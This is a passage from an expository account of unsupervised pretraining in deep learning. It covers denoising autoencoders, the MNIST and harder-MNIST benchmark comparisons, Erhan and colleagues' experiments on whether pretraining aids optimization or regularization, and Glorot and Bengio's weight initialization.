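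Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, changed the training task but not the code. Their denoising autoencoder receives a damaged copy of the input and has to reconstruct the original. A toy version has two pixels and one code unit, with all four weights at 0.5 and biases that stay at zero. Its training image is (1, 1).

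1. Set a random selection of the pixels to zero. Suppose this removes the second pixel and leaves (1, 0).
2. Encode the damaged image. The code unit's total is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.622.
3. Decode. Each pixel's total is 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.311, so both reconstructed pixels are σ(0.311) = 0.577.
4. Compare the reconstruction with the original (1, 1). Both pixels are too low by 0.423.
5. Backpropagate the error and update the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, both decoder weights rise by 0.1 × 0.423 × 0.622 = 0.026. The encoder weight from the first pixel rises by 0.010, and the one from the second pixel stays where it is, because its input was zero.

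Given the same damaged image, the autoencoder now puts both pixels at 0.581. It has started to learn that the second pixel tends to be on when the first one is. Copying the damaged input would give 0 for the second pixel, the worst possible answer, so the autoencoder can only do well by learning how pixels depend on each other. The method therefore makes little sense for data with only a few inputs.

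On MNIST, removing 25% of the pixels means setting 196 of the 784 to zero, with a new random selection each time an image is used. Inputs are damaged only while a layer is being trained. The trained encoder then processes clean images, and the next layer learns to reconstruct the resulting codes from damaged copies. Fine-tuning uses only undamaged data.

Training with this kind of noise differs from penalising large weights. Noise is equivalent to a form of regularization only when it is additive and very small, and deleting a quarter of the input is not a small change. Vincent and colleagues also compared the two methods on the natural image patches. With enough noise, the 200 code units became detectors for edges at particular positions and angles. With a weight penalty instead, they learned only blurry spots at all ten strengths tested.

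### The five-way comparison on MNIST

Bengio and colleagues compared five ways of training a network on MNIST, all of which ended with the same supervised training by gradient descent. The deep networks had three hidden layers, usually of 500 to 1,000 units each, and the researchers chose the sizes and the weight penalty on a validation set. The published errors were:

| Network | Training | Validation | Test |
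|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, RBM pretraining (DBN) | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Deep, autoencoder pretraining | 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Deep, layerwise pretraining with labels | 0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Deep, no pretraining | 0.004% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| One hidden layer, no pretraining | 0.004% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The technical report of August 2006 has the same test errors except for the DBN's, which was 1.4%, the same as the autoencoders'. According to both versions, the DBN was slow to train and the group had run fewer experiments with it, so its later improvement probably came from more tuning.

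It is hard to say whether the DBN was better than the stacked autoencoders. The gap of 0.2 points exceeds the 0.1 that Bengio and colleagues considered significant, but members of the same group later reported wider margins of error. In 2010, Vincent and colleagues reported error rates of 1.24% for a DBN, 1.40% for ordinary stacked autoencoders and 1.28% for denoising ones, each with a 95% confidence interval of more than 0.2 points either way. A support vector machine also scored 1.40%. The RBM may have had a small advantage over the plain autoencoder, but most of the benefit of pretraining didn't depend on using RBMs.

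Using labels to train each layer made a bigger difference. For the third row of the table, the researchers trained each new layer as the hidden layer of a small classifier, with the layers below held fixed and a temporary output layer on top. They discarded the output layer before training the next layer. This procedure was as greedy as the autoencoder version and differed only in what each layer had to learn. Its test error was 2.0%, compared with 1.4% for the autoencoder version.

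This seems odd at first, since the network will eventually be used to predict labels. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the supervised procedure is "too greedy". It trains each layer to keep information that helps a classifier with one hidden layer, but not to keep anything else. The layer may therefore discard information that would help predict the label only after several more layers had combined it.

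Parity is an extreme example, because knowing any 19 of 20 random bits doesn't help predict the answer. When a layer is too small to solve the whole problem, training it on the labels provides almost no signal about which bits to keep, while an autoencoder is trained to preserve all of them. Classifying digits is a much less extreme case, and Bengio and colleagues offered the loss of information only as a possible explanation. They didn't measure how much the layers had lost.

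Layerwise training with labels still beat no pretraining, with an error of 2.0% against 2.4%. Autoencoder pretraining lowered the deep network's error by a full point compared with no pretraining. About 0.4 points of that came with training layer by layer, and the other 0.6 with dropping the labels. But a network with one hidden layer had an error of 1.9%, so label-driven pretraining roughly made up for the harm done by the extra layers, and only the unsupervised versions benefited from depth.

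The strict order of training also mattered little, since it was enough for each layer to have its own unsupervised objective. Bengio and colleagues updated all the RBMs of a DBN at once, with each still trained only to model the output of the layer below. This worked at least as well as finishing one layer before starting the next, and it removed the need to decide how long to train each layer.

The training errors in the table are harder to explain, because the networks without pretraining made almost no mistakes on their training set. If pretraining mainly helps gradient descent find good weights, those networks should have done badly there. Bengio and colleagues followed up by testing networks with only 20 units in the top hidden layer.

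### When the inputs say little about the target

A model of digit images helps a classifier, but it's easy to invent a task where a model of the inputs is useless. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve and the target is the sine of the input plus some noise. A perfect model of the inputs is just the bell curve, which contains no information about the sine.

Bengio and colleagues took a realistic case from finance, predicting the next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns over periods of up to 504 days. They had 3,135 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and used networks with two hidden layers.

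| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, no pretraining | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| DBN, binary inputs | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| DBN, binary inputs, labels in first layer | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| DBN, Gaussian inputs | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| DBN, Gaussian inputs, labels in first layer | 27.5% | 31.4% |

Researchers had treated a grey pixel's brightness of 0.7 as a 70% chance that a binary unit was on, and this worked well enough. The DBN in the second row of the table treats averages of returns the same way, but here pretraining didn't help. The test error was two points higher than without pretraining, a difference within the noise for 1,000 examples. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layer, has the same errors in the table as this DBN on the training, validation and test sets. Either the pretrained network learned nothing beyond a linear rule, or someone copied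 a row by mistake.

Gaussian input units can take any value, and their mean is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Switching to them, with no other change, cut the test error from 45.0% to 35.8%.

The other remedy was to train the first layer on the labels as well as the inputs. Each update to the layer's weights combined contrastive divergence with the gradient from a temporary output layer that predicted the target. With Gaussian inputs, this reduced the error further, to 31.4%. Bengio and colleagues found that doing this in the first layer was enough, because the layers above tended to preserve the information about the target. This also fits their explanation of the MNIST result, since labels were harmful as a layer's only training signal but helped when the layer also had to model its input.

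On the cotton task, changing the input units gained 9.2 points and adding labels gained 4.4, but with binary inputs the labels gained only 1.3. Much of the failure came from using an RBM that modeled the inputs poorly. Bengio and colleagues present the task as a case where the inputs contain too little information about the target, but their results suggest that this was the smaller part of the problem.

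They also tried the Abalone data set, where the task is to estimate a shellfish's age from its measurements. The deep network without pretraining had a mean squared error of 4.20, and the best pretrained one had 4.18. Pretraining with a binary input model raised the error to 4.47. With a suitable input model, pretraining made almost no difference on this task.

### Harder versions of MNIST

MNIST was also a fairly easy test, because most methods did well on it. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) made it harder by rotating the digits to random angles, filling the background with random pixels or pieces of photographs, or combining rotation with photographic backgrounds. Each version had 10,000 training images, a sixth of the usual number, and 50,000 test images. They also added three tasks with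 artificial shapes: telling tall rectangles from wide ones, doing the same with rectangles filled with photographs, and deciding whether a white region is convex.

Two of these data sets, the ones with rotated digits, were faulty. The group later regenerated them, as Vincent and colleagues mention in a footnote to their 2008 paper, and some of the conclusions changed. On the original rotated digits, the support vector machine had the lowest error, 10.38% against 12.30% for the DBN. On the corrected data, the DBN had the lower error, 10.30% against 11.11%. The stacked autoencoders had originally done about as well on rotated digits with photographs (24.09%) as on upright ones (23.00%), which Larochelle and colleagues attributed to the autoencoders' sensitivity to settings. On the corrected data, the error for the rotated version was 51.93%, so the original result was probably due to the faulty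 data.

The table gives test errors in per cent, using the corrected data, and omits the shallow network's results on the two faulty sets. The shallow network has one hidden layer and no pretraining. All the stacked networks have three hidden layers.

| Task | SVM | Shallow network | One pretrained RBM layer | DBN | Stacked autoencoders | Stacked denoising autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
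| Plain digits | 3.03 | 4.69 | 3.94 | 3.11 | 3.46 | 2.84 |
| Rotated | 11.11 | – | 14.69 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Random background | 14.58 | 20.04 | 9.80 | 6.73 | 11.28 | 10.30 |
| Photo background | 22.61 | 27.41 | 16.15 | 16.31 | 23.00 | 16.68 |
| Rotated, photo background | 55.18 | – | 52.21 | 47.39 | 51.93 | 43.76 |
| Rectangles | 2.15 | 7.16 | 4.71 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 1.99 |
| Rectangles with photos | 24.04 | 33.20 | 23.69 | 22.50 | 24.05 | 21.59 |
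| Convex shapes | 19.13 | 32.25 | 19.92 | 18.63 | 18.41 | 19.06 |

The pretrained deep networks always beat the shallow network, often by a wide margin, and usually beat the support vector machine. Denoising improved on ordinary autoencoders in every task except convex shapes, where the difference was too small to be meaningful. It also mostly closed the gap with the DBN. The big exception was the random-background task, where the DBN's error was 6.73% and the denoising autoencoders' was 10.30%. An RBM treats its pixels as independent once the hidden units are fixed, so its hidden units don't have to represent independent noise, which made it especially well suited to this task.

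A single pretrained layer accounts for much of the improvement in the 2007 comparison, which has no deep network without pretraining to show what depth does on its own. On photo backgrounds, pretraining one layer cut the error from 27.41% to 16.15%, and two more layers didn't reduce it further. On convex shapes, the first layer cut the error from 32.25% to 19.92%, and the other two took off little more than a point. The first-layer gains overstate the effect of pretraining, because the shallow network without pretraining had at most 700 hidden units and the researchers allowed the pretrained layer to be much larger. Depth helped more clearly on rotated digits and random backgrounds.

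In 2010 Vincent and colleagues supplied the missing comparison for rotated digits on photographic backgrounds. Without pretraining, a network with three hidden layers got more than 89% of the test images wrong, about the same as the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The network had failed to train, so the result shows how badly training from random weights could go, but not how well a properly trained network would have done.

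They also trained a support vector machine (SVM) on features from a stack of denoising autoencoders, before any fine-tuning with labels. On full MNIST, this lowered the SVM's error from 1.40% to 0.94%. On rotated digits with photographs behind them, the error fell from 55.18% to 39.07%, which was lower than the fine-tuned network's. Features from the same network with random weights made the SVM perform worse. An SVM's result doesn't depend on where training starts, so the pretrained features themselves must have been better than raw pixels.

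Larochelle and colleagues were less sure that these results would carry over to real images. They made six more sets of digits, with background pixels that ranged from independent of their neighbours to strongly correlated with them, as in photographs. Every method made more errors as the correlation increased, and the advantage of the deep networks shrank. They also ran preliminary experiments on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys taken in different lighting and from different angles. The full images required networks too large to fit in memory, so they reduced the images to 54 by 54 pixels. The DBN had an error of 51.6% and the stacked autoencoders 48.0%. A support vector machine had 43.6%, and a network with one hidden layer and no pretraining did best, at 43.2%.

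## Why pretraining helped on small benchmarks

On MNIST, deep networks without pretraining learned their training set almost perfectly but still did worse on new digits than pretrained ones, which made it hard to say why pretraining helped. Over the next few years, researchers in Montréal tried to explain this, and their preferred explanation changed.

### What each explanation predicts

The simplest explanation is that pretraining helped only by making the weights larger than the small random ones training otherwise starts with. If so, random weights of the same sizes as the pretrained ones should work just as well, and the network doesn't need to learn anything from the images first.

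According to the optimization account, gradient descent from random weights ends at a poor solution, and pretraining provides starting weights from which it can reach a better one. Fine-tuning minimises the same loss with or without pretraining, so a better solution here means a lower loss on the training set, and a benefit that appears as lower training error is an optimization effect.

Regularization means limiting a network's freedom to fit its training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights, so that it does better on new ones. A large network can fit its training set in many ways, only some of which work on new images. Pretraining could act as a regularizer if it confines the search to weights that also capture the structure of the images. A pretrained network should then have a lower test error than one without pretraining that has the same training error. Pretraining may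 even raise the training error.

Pretraining could help optimization and regularize at the same time, and the balance could differ from task to task.

### A top layer of 20 units

In 2006 Bengio and colleagues favoured optimization as the explanation, so they had to explain why training errors were near zero. They reasoned that the last hidden layer and the output layer form an ordinary shallow network, which with hundreds of hidden units can learn the training set almost perfectly even if the layers below supply poor features. Gradient descent might therefore be training the lower layers badly even though the training error was low. To limit how much the top layers could compensate, they retrained the networks with only 20 units in the top hidden layer.

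| Network, 20 units in the top hidden layer | Training error | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, autoencoder pretraining | 0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Deep, layerwise pretraining with labels | 0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Deep, no pretraining | 0.59% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| One hidden layer, no pretraining | 3.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The deep network without pretraining now misclassified about six in every thousand training images, while the pretrained ones still misclassified none. Its results also varied widely between random starts, as expected if success depended on where gradient descent began. Bengio and colleagues thought this clearly confirmed their explanation. They wrote in the abstract of their published paper that pretraining "mostly helps the optimization".

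The same table contains evidence for regularization, though. The network pretrained layer by layer with labels and the one pretrained with autoencoders both reached 0% training error, but their test errors were 1.9% and 1.6%, so lower training error can't explain the difference. In the network without pretraining, shrinking the top layer raised training error from 0.004% to 0.59% and lowered test error from 2.4% to 2.2%, as a regularizer would. But 0.2 points is not much for a network whose results varied so widely.

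In 2009, Larochelle and colleagues credited pretraining with both roles. They pointed to early stopping, which ends training when the validation error stops improving. Stopping fine-tuning early leaves the weights fairly close to their pretrained values, much as a penalty on large weights keeps them close to zero. They also suggested that many solutions have low training error but few of them work well on new data, so a random start will usually miss the good ones.

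### Four hundred random starts

*Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010) tested the explanations against each other in experiments that took months of computing time on a cluster. Yoshua Bengio's group was partly checking its own earlier claim.

The researchers trained networks with one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units, all of equal width within a network. They pretrained some with RBMs, some with denoising autoencoders and some not at all. On MNIST, they pretrained each layer for 50 passes through the data, then trained the whole network for 50 passes with labels. For each type and depth of network, they chose the settings on a validation set using ten random seeds, which fix the random numbers in a run, including the initial weights. They then trained networks with those settings from up to 400 new seeds. Earlier comparisons had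 used one seed or a handful, so chance could have decided their results.

Pretrained networks had more settings to tune. Besides tuning the width, learning rate and weight penalty, the researchers tried five pretraining learning rates, four corruption levels, and both tied and untied weights. If they ran every combination, they tried 40 times as many configurations for a denoising stack as for a network without pretraining. The new seeds reduce the effect of luck on the final results, but they don't correct for the unequal tuning.

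With pretraining, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four and rose at five. Without it, test error rose after two layers, and the researchers could not train networks with five. Pretrained networks with up to four layers gave similar results from nearly every random seed. Beyond two layers, the results of networks without pretraining varied increasingly, with a growing number of very bad runs.

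Erhan and colleagues concluded that extra depth makes a random start more likely to lead to a poor "apparent local minimum", meaning a point where gradient descent makes no further noticeable progress. This also helps explain why deep networks had a poor reputation before 2006, since someone who trained a few of them from random weights could easily have got only bad ones.

### Resampling the pretrained weights

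To test whether the size of the weights explained the benefit, Erhan and colleagues made random weights that matched the pretrained ones in size:

1. Pretrain a network and make a histogram of the weights and another of the biases in each layer.
2. Draw every weight and bias of a new network independently from the histogram for its layer.
3. Train the new network with labels as usual.

The new network has the same mix of large and small weights as the pretrained one. But a pretrained unit detects a pen stroke because particular pixels have large weights, and drawing each weight independently destroys that arrangement.

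| Initial weights | Test error, one hidden layer | Test error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random, standard range | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.77% ± 0.10 |
| Random, resampled from pretrained weights | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.69% ± 0.11 |
| Pretrained | 1.41% ± 0.07 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

The margins are standard deviations across seeds. With two hidden layers, the resampled weights did 0.08 points better than the standard ones, which is a fifth of the gain from pretraining and less than the usual difference between seeds. With one hidden layer, they did worse. So the size of the pretrained weights explains little of the benefit, at least in these networks.

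The size of the initial weights may still matter, because Erhan and colleagues tested only the sizes that pretraining happened to produce. Those included an unusually large share of extreme values, which they thought might harm a network when placed at random. Another range of random weights could have worked much better than the standard one. They also resampled weights only in networks with one or two hidden layers, which already trained well from random weights. A benefit from better random weights was most likely to show up in the four-layer and five-layer networks, where standard random weights worked very poorly.

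The table also shows that pretraining lowered the error by 0.40 points with either one or two hidden layers. In a network with one hidden layer, the error signal has only one layer of hidden units to reach, and researchers had trained such networks successfully since the 1980s. Much of the benefit on MNIST therefore can't have come from solving a problem specific to deep networks.

### Training cost and test cost

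Separating optimization from regularization requires comparing networks on their training sets, but error rates are too coarse for this when nearly all are close to zero. Erhan and colleagues instead used the loss that fine-tuning minimizes, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and 0.99 gives 0.010. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

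One experiment measured the training and test costs of 400 pretrained networks and 400 others after every pass through the training data. At the same training cost, the pretrained networks consistently had a lower test cost. With two or three hidden layers, their final training cost was not generally lower and was often higher. The regularization account predicts this result, whereas one would expect the opposite if pretraining mainly helped gradient descent fit the training set.

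With one hidden layer, however, pretraining lowered the training loss. This is odd, because the shallowest network should need the least help with optimization. Erhan and colleagues suggest that each pretrained layer may lose some information about the label. RBM training, for instance, doesn't encourage hidden units to represent parts of the input that are independent of everything else. Fine-tuning a deep network then has to bring this information up through several layers, while a network with a single layer has less to recover. They present this as a further hypothesis and don't test it.

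They then varied the width of the layers from 25 to 800 units. Pretraining with either RBMs or denoising autoencoders helped wide networks at every depth but made narrow ones worse. This pattern makes sense if pretraining is a regularizer, because restricting a network with 800 units per layer still leaves it enough capacity, while restricting one with only 25 does harm. A narrow pretrained layer may use up its few units on slant and thickness, while a wide one can also represent more useful features.

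Erhan and colleagues considered this result incompatible with a pure optimization effect. It does rule out the idea that pretraining always gives gradient descent a better start. But the narrow networks could also have done worse because a layer full of features for slant and thickness is a bad starting point for optimization. We can't tell whether that is the reason from poor test results at small widths without also seeing the training losses.

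On MNIST, an ordinary regularizer (a small penalty on the absolute values or squares of the weights) could help a network without pretraining, but far less than pretraining did. Such a penalty favours small weights regardless of the data, while pretraining favours weights that capture how the images vary.

### The 20-unit test again

Erhan and colleagues also repeated the 2006 experiment by Bengio and colleagues that had supported the optimization account. The original experiment used early stopping, which may have halted the networks without pretraining while their training error was still falling.

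The result reversed when Bengio's group removed a flaw in the experiment, its use of early stopping. Pretrained networks with 20 units in the top layer then had a higher training loss than networks without pretraining, but still had a lower test loss. The group had therefore failed to reproduce the main evidence for its own explanation.

The two experiments used different measures, so the reversal is a little less complete than it sounds. In 2006 the researchers reported the share of training images the network misclassified, and in 2010 they plotted the training loss. A pretrained network can classify every training image correctly and still have a higher loss than another network if it is less confident in its answers. But the optimization account says that pretraining helps gradient descent minimise the loss, and in the 2010 experiment it didn't.

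### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is the set of all starting weights from which gradient descent reaches the same solution. On this view, pretraining helps because it starts gradient descent in a basin that leads to a better solution.

Erhan and colleagues wrote the idea down as follows. Divide the possible weights into basins $R_1, R_2, \dots$ with volumes $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and let $\pi_k$ be the probability that pretraining ends in basin $k$. Starting from pretrained weights is then like having a prior belief about the weights $\theta$,

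$$P(\theta) = \frac{\pi_k}{v_k} \quad \text{for } \theta \text{ in } R_k$$

and a prior belief corresponds to a penalty of $-\log P(\theta)$ on the weights. Random starts have a prior of the same form, with the probability $r_k$ of landing in basin $k$ by chance in place of $\pi_k$.

Suppose there are 100 basins of equal volume and a random start is equally likely to land in any of them. Every basin then has the same penalty. Now suppose pretraining lands in one particular basin 90% of the time and in each of the others about 0.1% of the time. The penalty for each of the other basins is now higher than the penalty for that one by log(0.9/0.00101), or about 6.8. The penalty is constant within a basin, so unlike a weight penalty, it adds nothing to the gradient during fine-tuning and only affects which basin fine-tuning starts in. Erhan and colleagues offered the formula only as an illustration,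 since nobody can calculate the volumes or the probabilities for a real network.

For pretraining to have a lasting effect, fine-tuning must stay in the basin where it starts. When training starts from random weights, the weights are small, the sigmoid units are nearly linear, and a small change can still move the network into another basin. As training makes the weights grow, the units use the curved parts of their range, the loss surface develops more peaks and troughs, and gradient descent can no longer leave its basin. The examples the network learns from first therefore have a lasting influence, and pretraining makes those the unlabelled images rather than whichever labelled examples happen to come first.

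Erhan and colleagues looked in the trained networks for signs that fine-tuning stays in one basin. In a pretrained DBN, first-layer units detected strokes, second-layer units detected parts of digits, and third-layer units detected whole digits. After 7.5 million updates with labels, the units looked nearly the same, with the third layer changing most and the first layer least. The second and third layers of a network without pretraining were much harder to interpret. The small changes in the first layer fit the idea of a single basin, but error signals that fade on their way down would also leave that layer nearly unchanged.

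They also followed the networks during training. Comparing weights directly is not much use, because reordering a network's hidden units changes how its weights look but not the function it computes. They therefore described each network by its outputs on the whole test set, a list of 100,000 numbers (ten outputs for each of 10,000 images). They did this after each pass through the training data for 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without, all with two hidden layers, and used two standard methods to plot the lists as points in two dimensions.

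The pretrained networks started in a different region from the networks without pretraining and stayed there. Within each group, the networks moved together at first, but after about seven passes through the data their paths separated and did not come close again. This suggests that each was heading into its own apparent local minimum. The pretrained networks occupied a much smaller area and became more alike during training, while the others became less alike. Flattening points with 100,000 coordinates into a map inevitably distorts some distances, so the map is fairly weak evidence about the shape of the loss surface. The pretrained networks also had a narrower spread of test errors, so one would expect them to agree more closely with each other.

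On a set of small images of triangles and squares, the researchers checked whether training had ended in a minimum. They moved the trained weights a short distance in each of seven random gradient directions, and the training error rose every time. This makes a plateau or a saddle point (a place that is lowest in some directions and highest in others) less likely, but seven directions are very few for a network with thousands of weights. A full check would have taken too much computation.

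### Training on InfiniteMNIST

An ordinary regularizer's effect fades as the training set grows, because a network with enough examples has few chance patterns left to fit. To test whether pretraining's effect also faded, Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, a practically endless stream of different images that Gaëlle Loosli and colleagues had created by applying random elastic distortions to the MNIST digits.

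The pretrained networks made 2.5 million updates without labels and then 7.5 million with labels. The networks without pretraining made 10 million updates with labels, so they had a third more labelled training. No network saw the same image twice. The researchers measured the error on each image before the network trained on it and averaged over blocks of 100,000, so this online error estimates the network's error on new data.

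Pretraining helped networks with one hidden layer and networks with three, and its advantage did not shrink as the number of examples grew. Without pretraining, three hidden layers did worse than one, even with this much data. The best results came from three layers of denoising autoencoders. The best strength for penalties on large weights had fallen to zero.

In another test, the researchers reran two trained networks on all 10 million images from the stream. Each had one hidden layer, and only one had been pretrained, as an RBM. The pretrained network made fewer errors throughout, so its training error was lower, which is by definition an optimization effect. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST experiments, in which pretraining often raised the training cost.

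The basins could reconcile the results if pretraining always leads to one whose solution works well on digits in general. With 50,000 training images, other basins may contain solutions that fit those images better but new ones worse, so pretraining looks like regularization. With an endless stream of images, the training images hardly differ from digits in general, so the solution that works best on new images also has the lowest training error. The same choice of basin then looks like better optimization.

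In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) still describe pretraining's role as predominantly regularization, but say that the online results call for "a somewhat more nuanced interpretation". In the longer paper, the researchers admit that the two kinds of effect seem to contradict each other and suggest letting go of the labels. The disagreement is partly about words, because people don't normally use "regularization" to describe something that works just as well with unlimited data.

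All the images in InfiniteMNIST are distortions of the same MNIST digits, so they vary endlessly in shape but include no handwriting from new people. Each curve also comes from a single random seed. On MNIST, the results of deep networks without pretraining varied a lot between seeds, so one run with three hidden layers may not be typical. The comparison between networks with one hidden layer is more reliable because their results varied much less.

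### Early examples and partial pretraining

If the first examples determine which basin the network ends up in, replacing them should change the final network more than replacing later ones. Erhan and colleagues divided the 10 million images into ten blocks of a million. For each block, they trained ten networks with one hidden layer, replacing that block with a different set of new images each time. They then measured how much the ten networks' outputs differed on a fixed set of test images.

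Replacing early images generally changed the outputs more than replacing later ones. The last images were an exception, because the learning rate was constant and no further training followed to weaken their influence. Pretraining made the outputs less sensitive to the choice of images. Even the first labelled images had less influence on a pretrained network than on one without pretraining. The pretrained network had already been trained on 2.5 million images by then, and according to the basin account, further training could not easily move it to a different basin.

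This experiment supports the idea that early examples influence the result of training, but it used networks with a single hidden layer, where starting from random weights caused little trouble. Erhan and colleagues didn't report the same measurement for deep networks, which their account of basins is mainly about.

The researchers also took a network with three hidden layers and pretrained none of them, the lowest one, the lowest two, or all three, giving the rest random weights. Networks did better on new images with each additional pretrained layer, but the largest gain did not come from the first one. Pretraining the lowest two made a large difference. If the main problem were that the error signal fades on its way down, pretraining the lowest layer should have brought most of the benefit, because that layer learns least from the labels. The researchers found the results ambiguous about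 whether the lower or the upper layers are harder to train.

On ordinary MNIST, pretraining more layers raised the final training loss but lowered the test loss. This is some of the clearest evidence in the paper that pretraining acts as a regularizer, since the networks differed only in how many layers had pretrained weights.

Erhan and colleagues suggested that layers are hard to train together because a lower layer needs to supply what the layers above will eventually use, but those layers are still changing and the gradient reflects only what they currently do. The upper layers have the easier task of using whatever they get from below. Pretraining gives the lower layers their own target, which is to represent the main ways the images vary. This explanation fits the partial-pretraining finding that a second pretrained layer still helps, but it doesn't predict that the first would help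 less than the second.

### Deep autoencoders and the choice of random weights

Regularization can't explain everything that pretraining did, even on small images. Without pretraining, Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoder for artificial curves could not even learn its training set. Erhan and colleagues accepted this as a strong sign that pretraining had helped optimization. They guessed that this case differed because of the autoencoder's bottleneck, its small code layer.

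The researchers' own classifiers with 20 units in the top layer also had a kind of bottleneck, but showed no such effect. However, a classifier only needs to pass on which of ten digits is in the image, while the curve autoencoder has to compress the entire image into six numbers. The guess is therefore still reasonable, and the researchers left it for future work.

The five-layer classifiers failed to train at all without pretraining, so pretraining solved an optimization problem for them, as it did for the autoencoders. The evidence for regularization comes from networks with one to three hidden layers, where gradient descent from random weights already reached a low training cost. It is quite possible that pretraining mostly regularized the shallower networks and mostly helped the deepest ones to train.

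All these experiments compared pretraining with one way of training from random weights. The networks used sigmoid units and plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after individual examples. The initial weights came from a uniform distribution between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to a unit. For a unit that receives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the range is −0.036 to 0.036. This initialization was common at the time but turned out to be poorly suited to deep networks.

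Erhan and colleagues also used only MNIST digits and shapes of 10 by 10 pixels, and they acknowledged that other data might have led them to other conclusions. They did not report trying to train the five-layer networks from a different range of random weights.

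## Training from random weights: initialization, optimizers and rectified units

Pretraining had looked indispensable for Erhan and colleagues' classifiers with five hidden layers and for Hinton and Salakhutdinov's deep autoencoder for artificial curves, because neither had trained successfully from random weights. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers trained networks this deep without pretraining. Some chose better random starting weights, some used a better optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), and some replaced the sigmoid and tanh units.

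### How the usual random weights weakened the signal

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) studied the internal behavior of deep networks as they trained from random weights. Like Erhan and colleagues, they first drew the weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a unit with $k$ inputs, the usual range at the time.

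A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so these weights have variance $1/(3k)$. Near its midpoint a tanh unit has a slope of 1 and outputs roughly its total, which is a sum of $k$ products of a weight and an input. If the weights are independent and the inputs average zero, the variances add up:

$$\text{Var}[\text{output}] \approx k \cdot \text{Var}[W] \cdot \text{Var}[\text{input}] = k \cdot \frac{1}{3k} \cdot \text{Var}[\text{input}] = \frac{\text{Var}[\text{input}]}{3}$$

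Each layer therefore cuts the signal's variance to a third, and five layers cut it to $(1/3)^5 = 1/243$. The signal's typical size is the square root of its variance, so it falls to about a sixteenth. If the layers are equally wide, each layer also cuts the variance of the backpropagated error signal to a third.

In tanh networks, this initially shrinks the weight gradients by about the same factor in every layer, rather than most in the lowest layers as in Hochreiter's analysis. The gradient for a weight is the activity entering from below times the error signal arriving from above. Activity is strong and the error signal weak at the bottom of the network, and the reverse holds at the top. The variance of every weight's gradient therefore contains the same factor $(1/3)^d$ in a network with $d$ layers of weights. Glorot and Bengio measured the gradients just after initialization and found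 them roughly equal in all layers. During training they became unequal, with larger gradients in the lower layers.

Sigmoid units make the problem worse. With small weights, their outputs stay near 1/2 in every layer, so stronger activity in the lower layers can't make up for a weaker error signal. Their slope is at most 1/4, which reduces the variance of the error signal by a further factor of 16, so each layer passes back only 1/48 of it. In a network with five equally wide hidden layers, the signal takes four steps from the top hidden layer to the bottom one, and its typical size shrinks by a factor of $48^2$, or about 2,300. Erhan and colleagues' five-layer networks had sigmoid units and the usual range of weights, so they began training in roughly this state.

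To keep the signal's variance constant on the way up, a layer with $n_{in}$ inputs and $n_{out}$ units needs $n_{in}\,\text{Var}[W] = 1$. To keep the error signal's variance constant on the way down, it needs $n_{out}\,\text{Var}[W] = 1$. Both can hold only if the two numbers are equal, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

$$\text{Var}[W] = \frac{2}{n_{in} + n_{out}}$$

Setting $a^2/3$ equal to this gives a uniform range of $\pm\sqrt{6/(n_{in}+n_{out})}$. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, that is ±0.055 instead of ±0.032. In a network with equally wide layers, the only change is to multiply the initial weights by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

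### What the wider range achieved

Glorot and Bengio tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. In one task, the network had to name the one or two shapes, sometimes overlapping, in each of an endless stream of computer-generated images. The other tasks used MNIST, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and tiny grey images from ImageNet in ten broad classes such as birds and furniture. Besides sigmoid and tanh units, they tried the softsign, $u/(1+|u|)$, which resembles tanh but flattens more slowly. The table gives test errors in per cent.

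| Units | Initial weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | usual range | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh | usual range | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh | new range | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign | usual range | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |
| Softsign | new range | 16.06 | 1.72 | 53.8 | 68.13 |

With tanh units, the wider range nearly halved the error on the shapes. On MNIST it led to only 12 fewer errors on 10,000 digits, and the resulting error of 1.64% was still higher than the roughly 1.4% that Erhan and colleagues had reached with pretraining and only one or two hidden layers. This is what one would expect if better initial weights replaced pretraining's optimization effect but not its regularization effect. A network trained on an endless stream of shapes can hardly overfit, so nearly all the difficulty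 lies in optimization, whereas on MNIST even the older networks had learned their training set.

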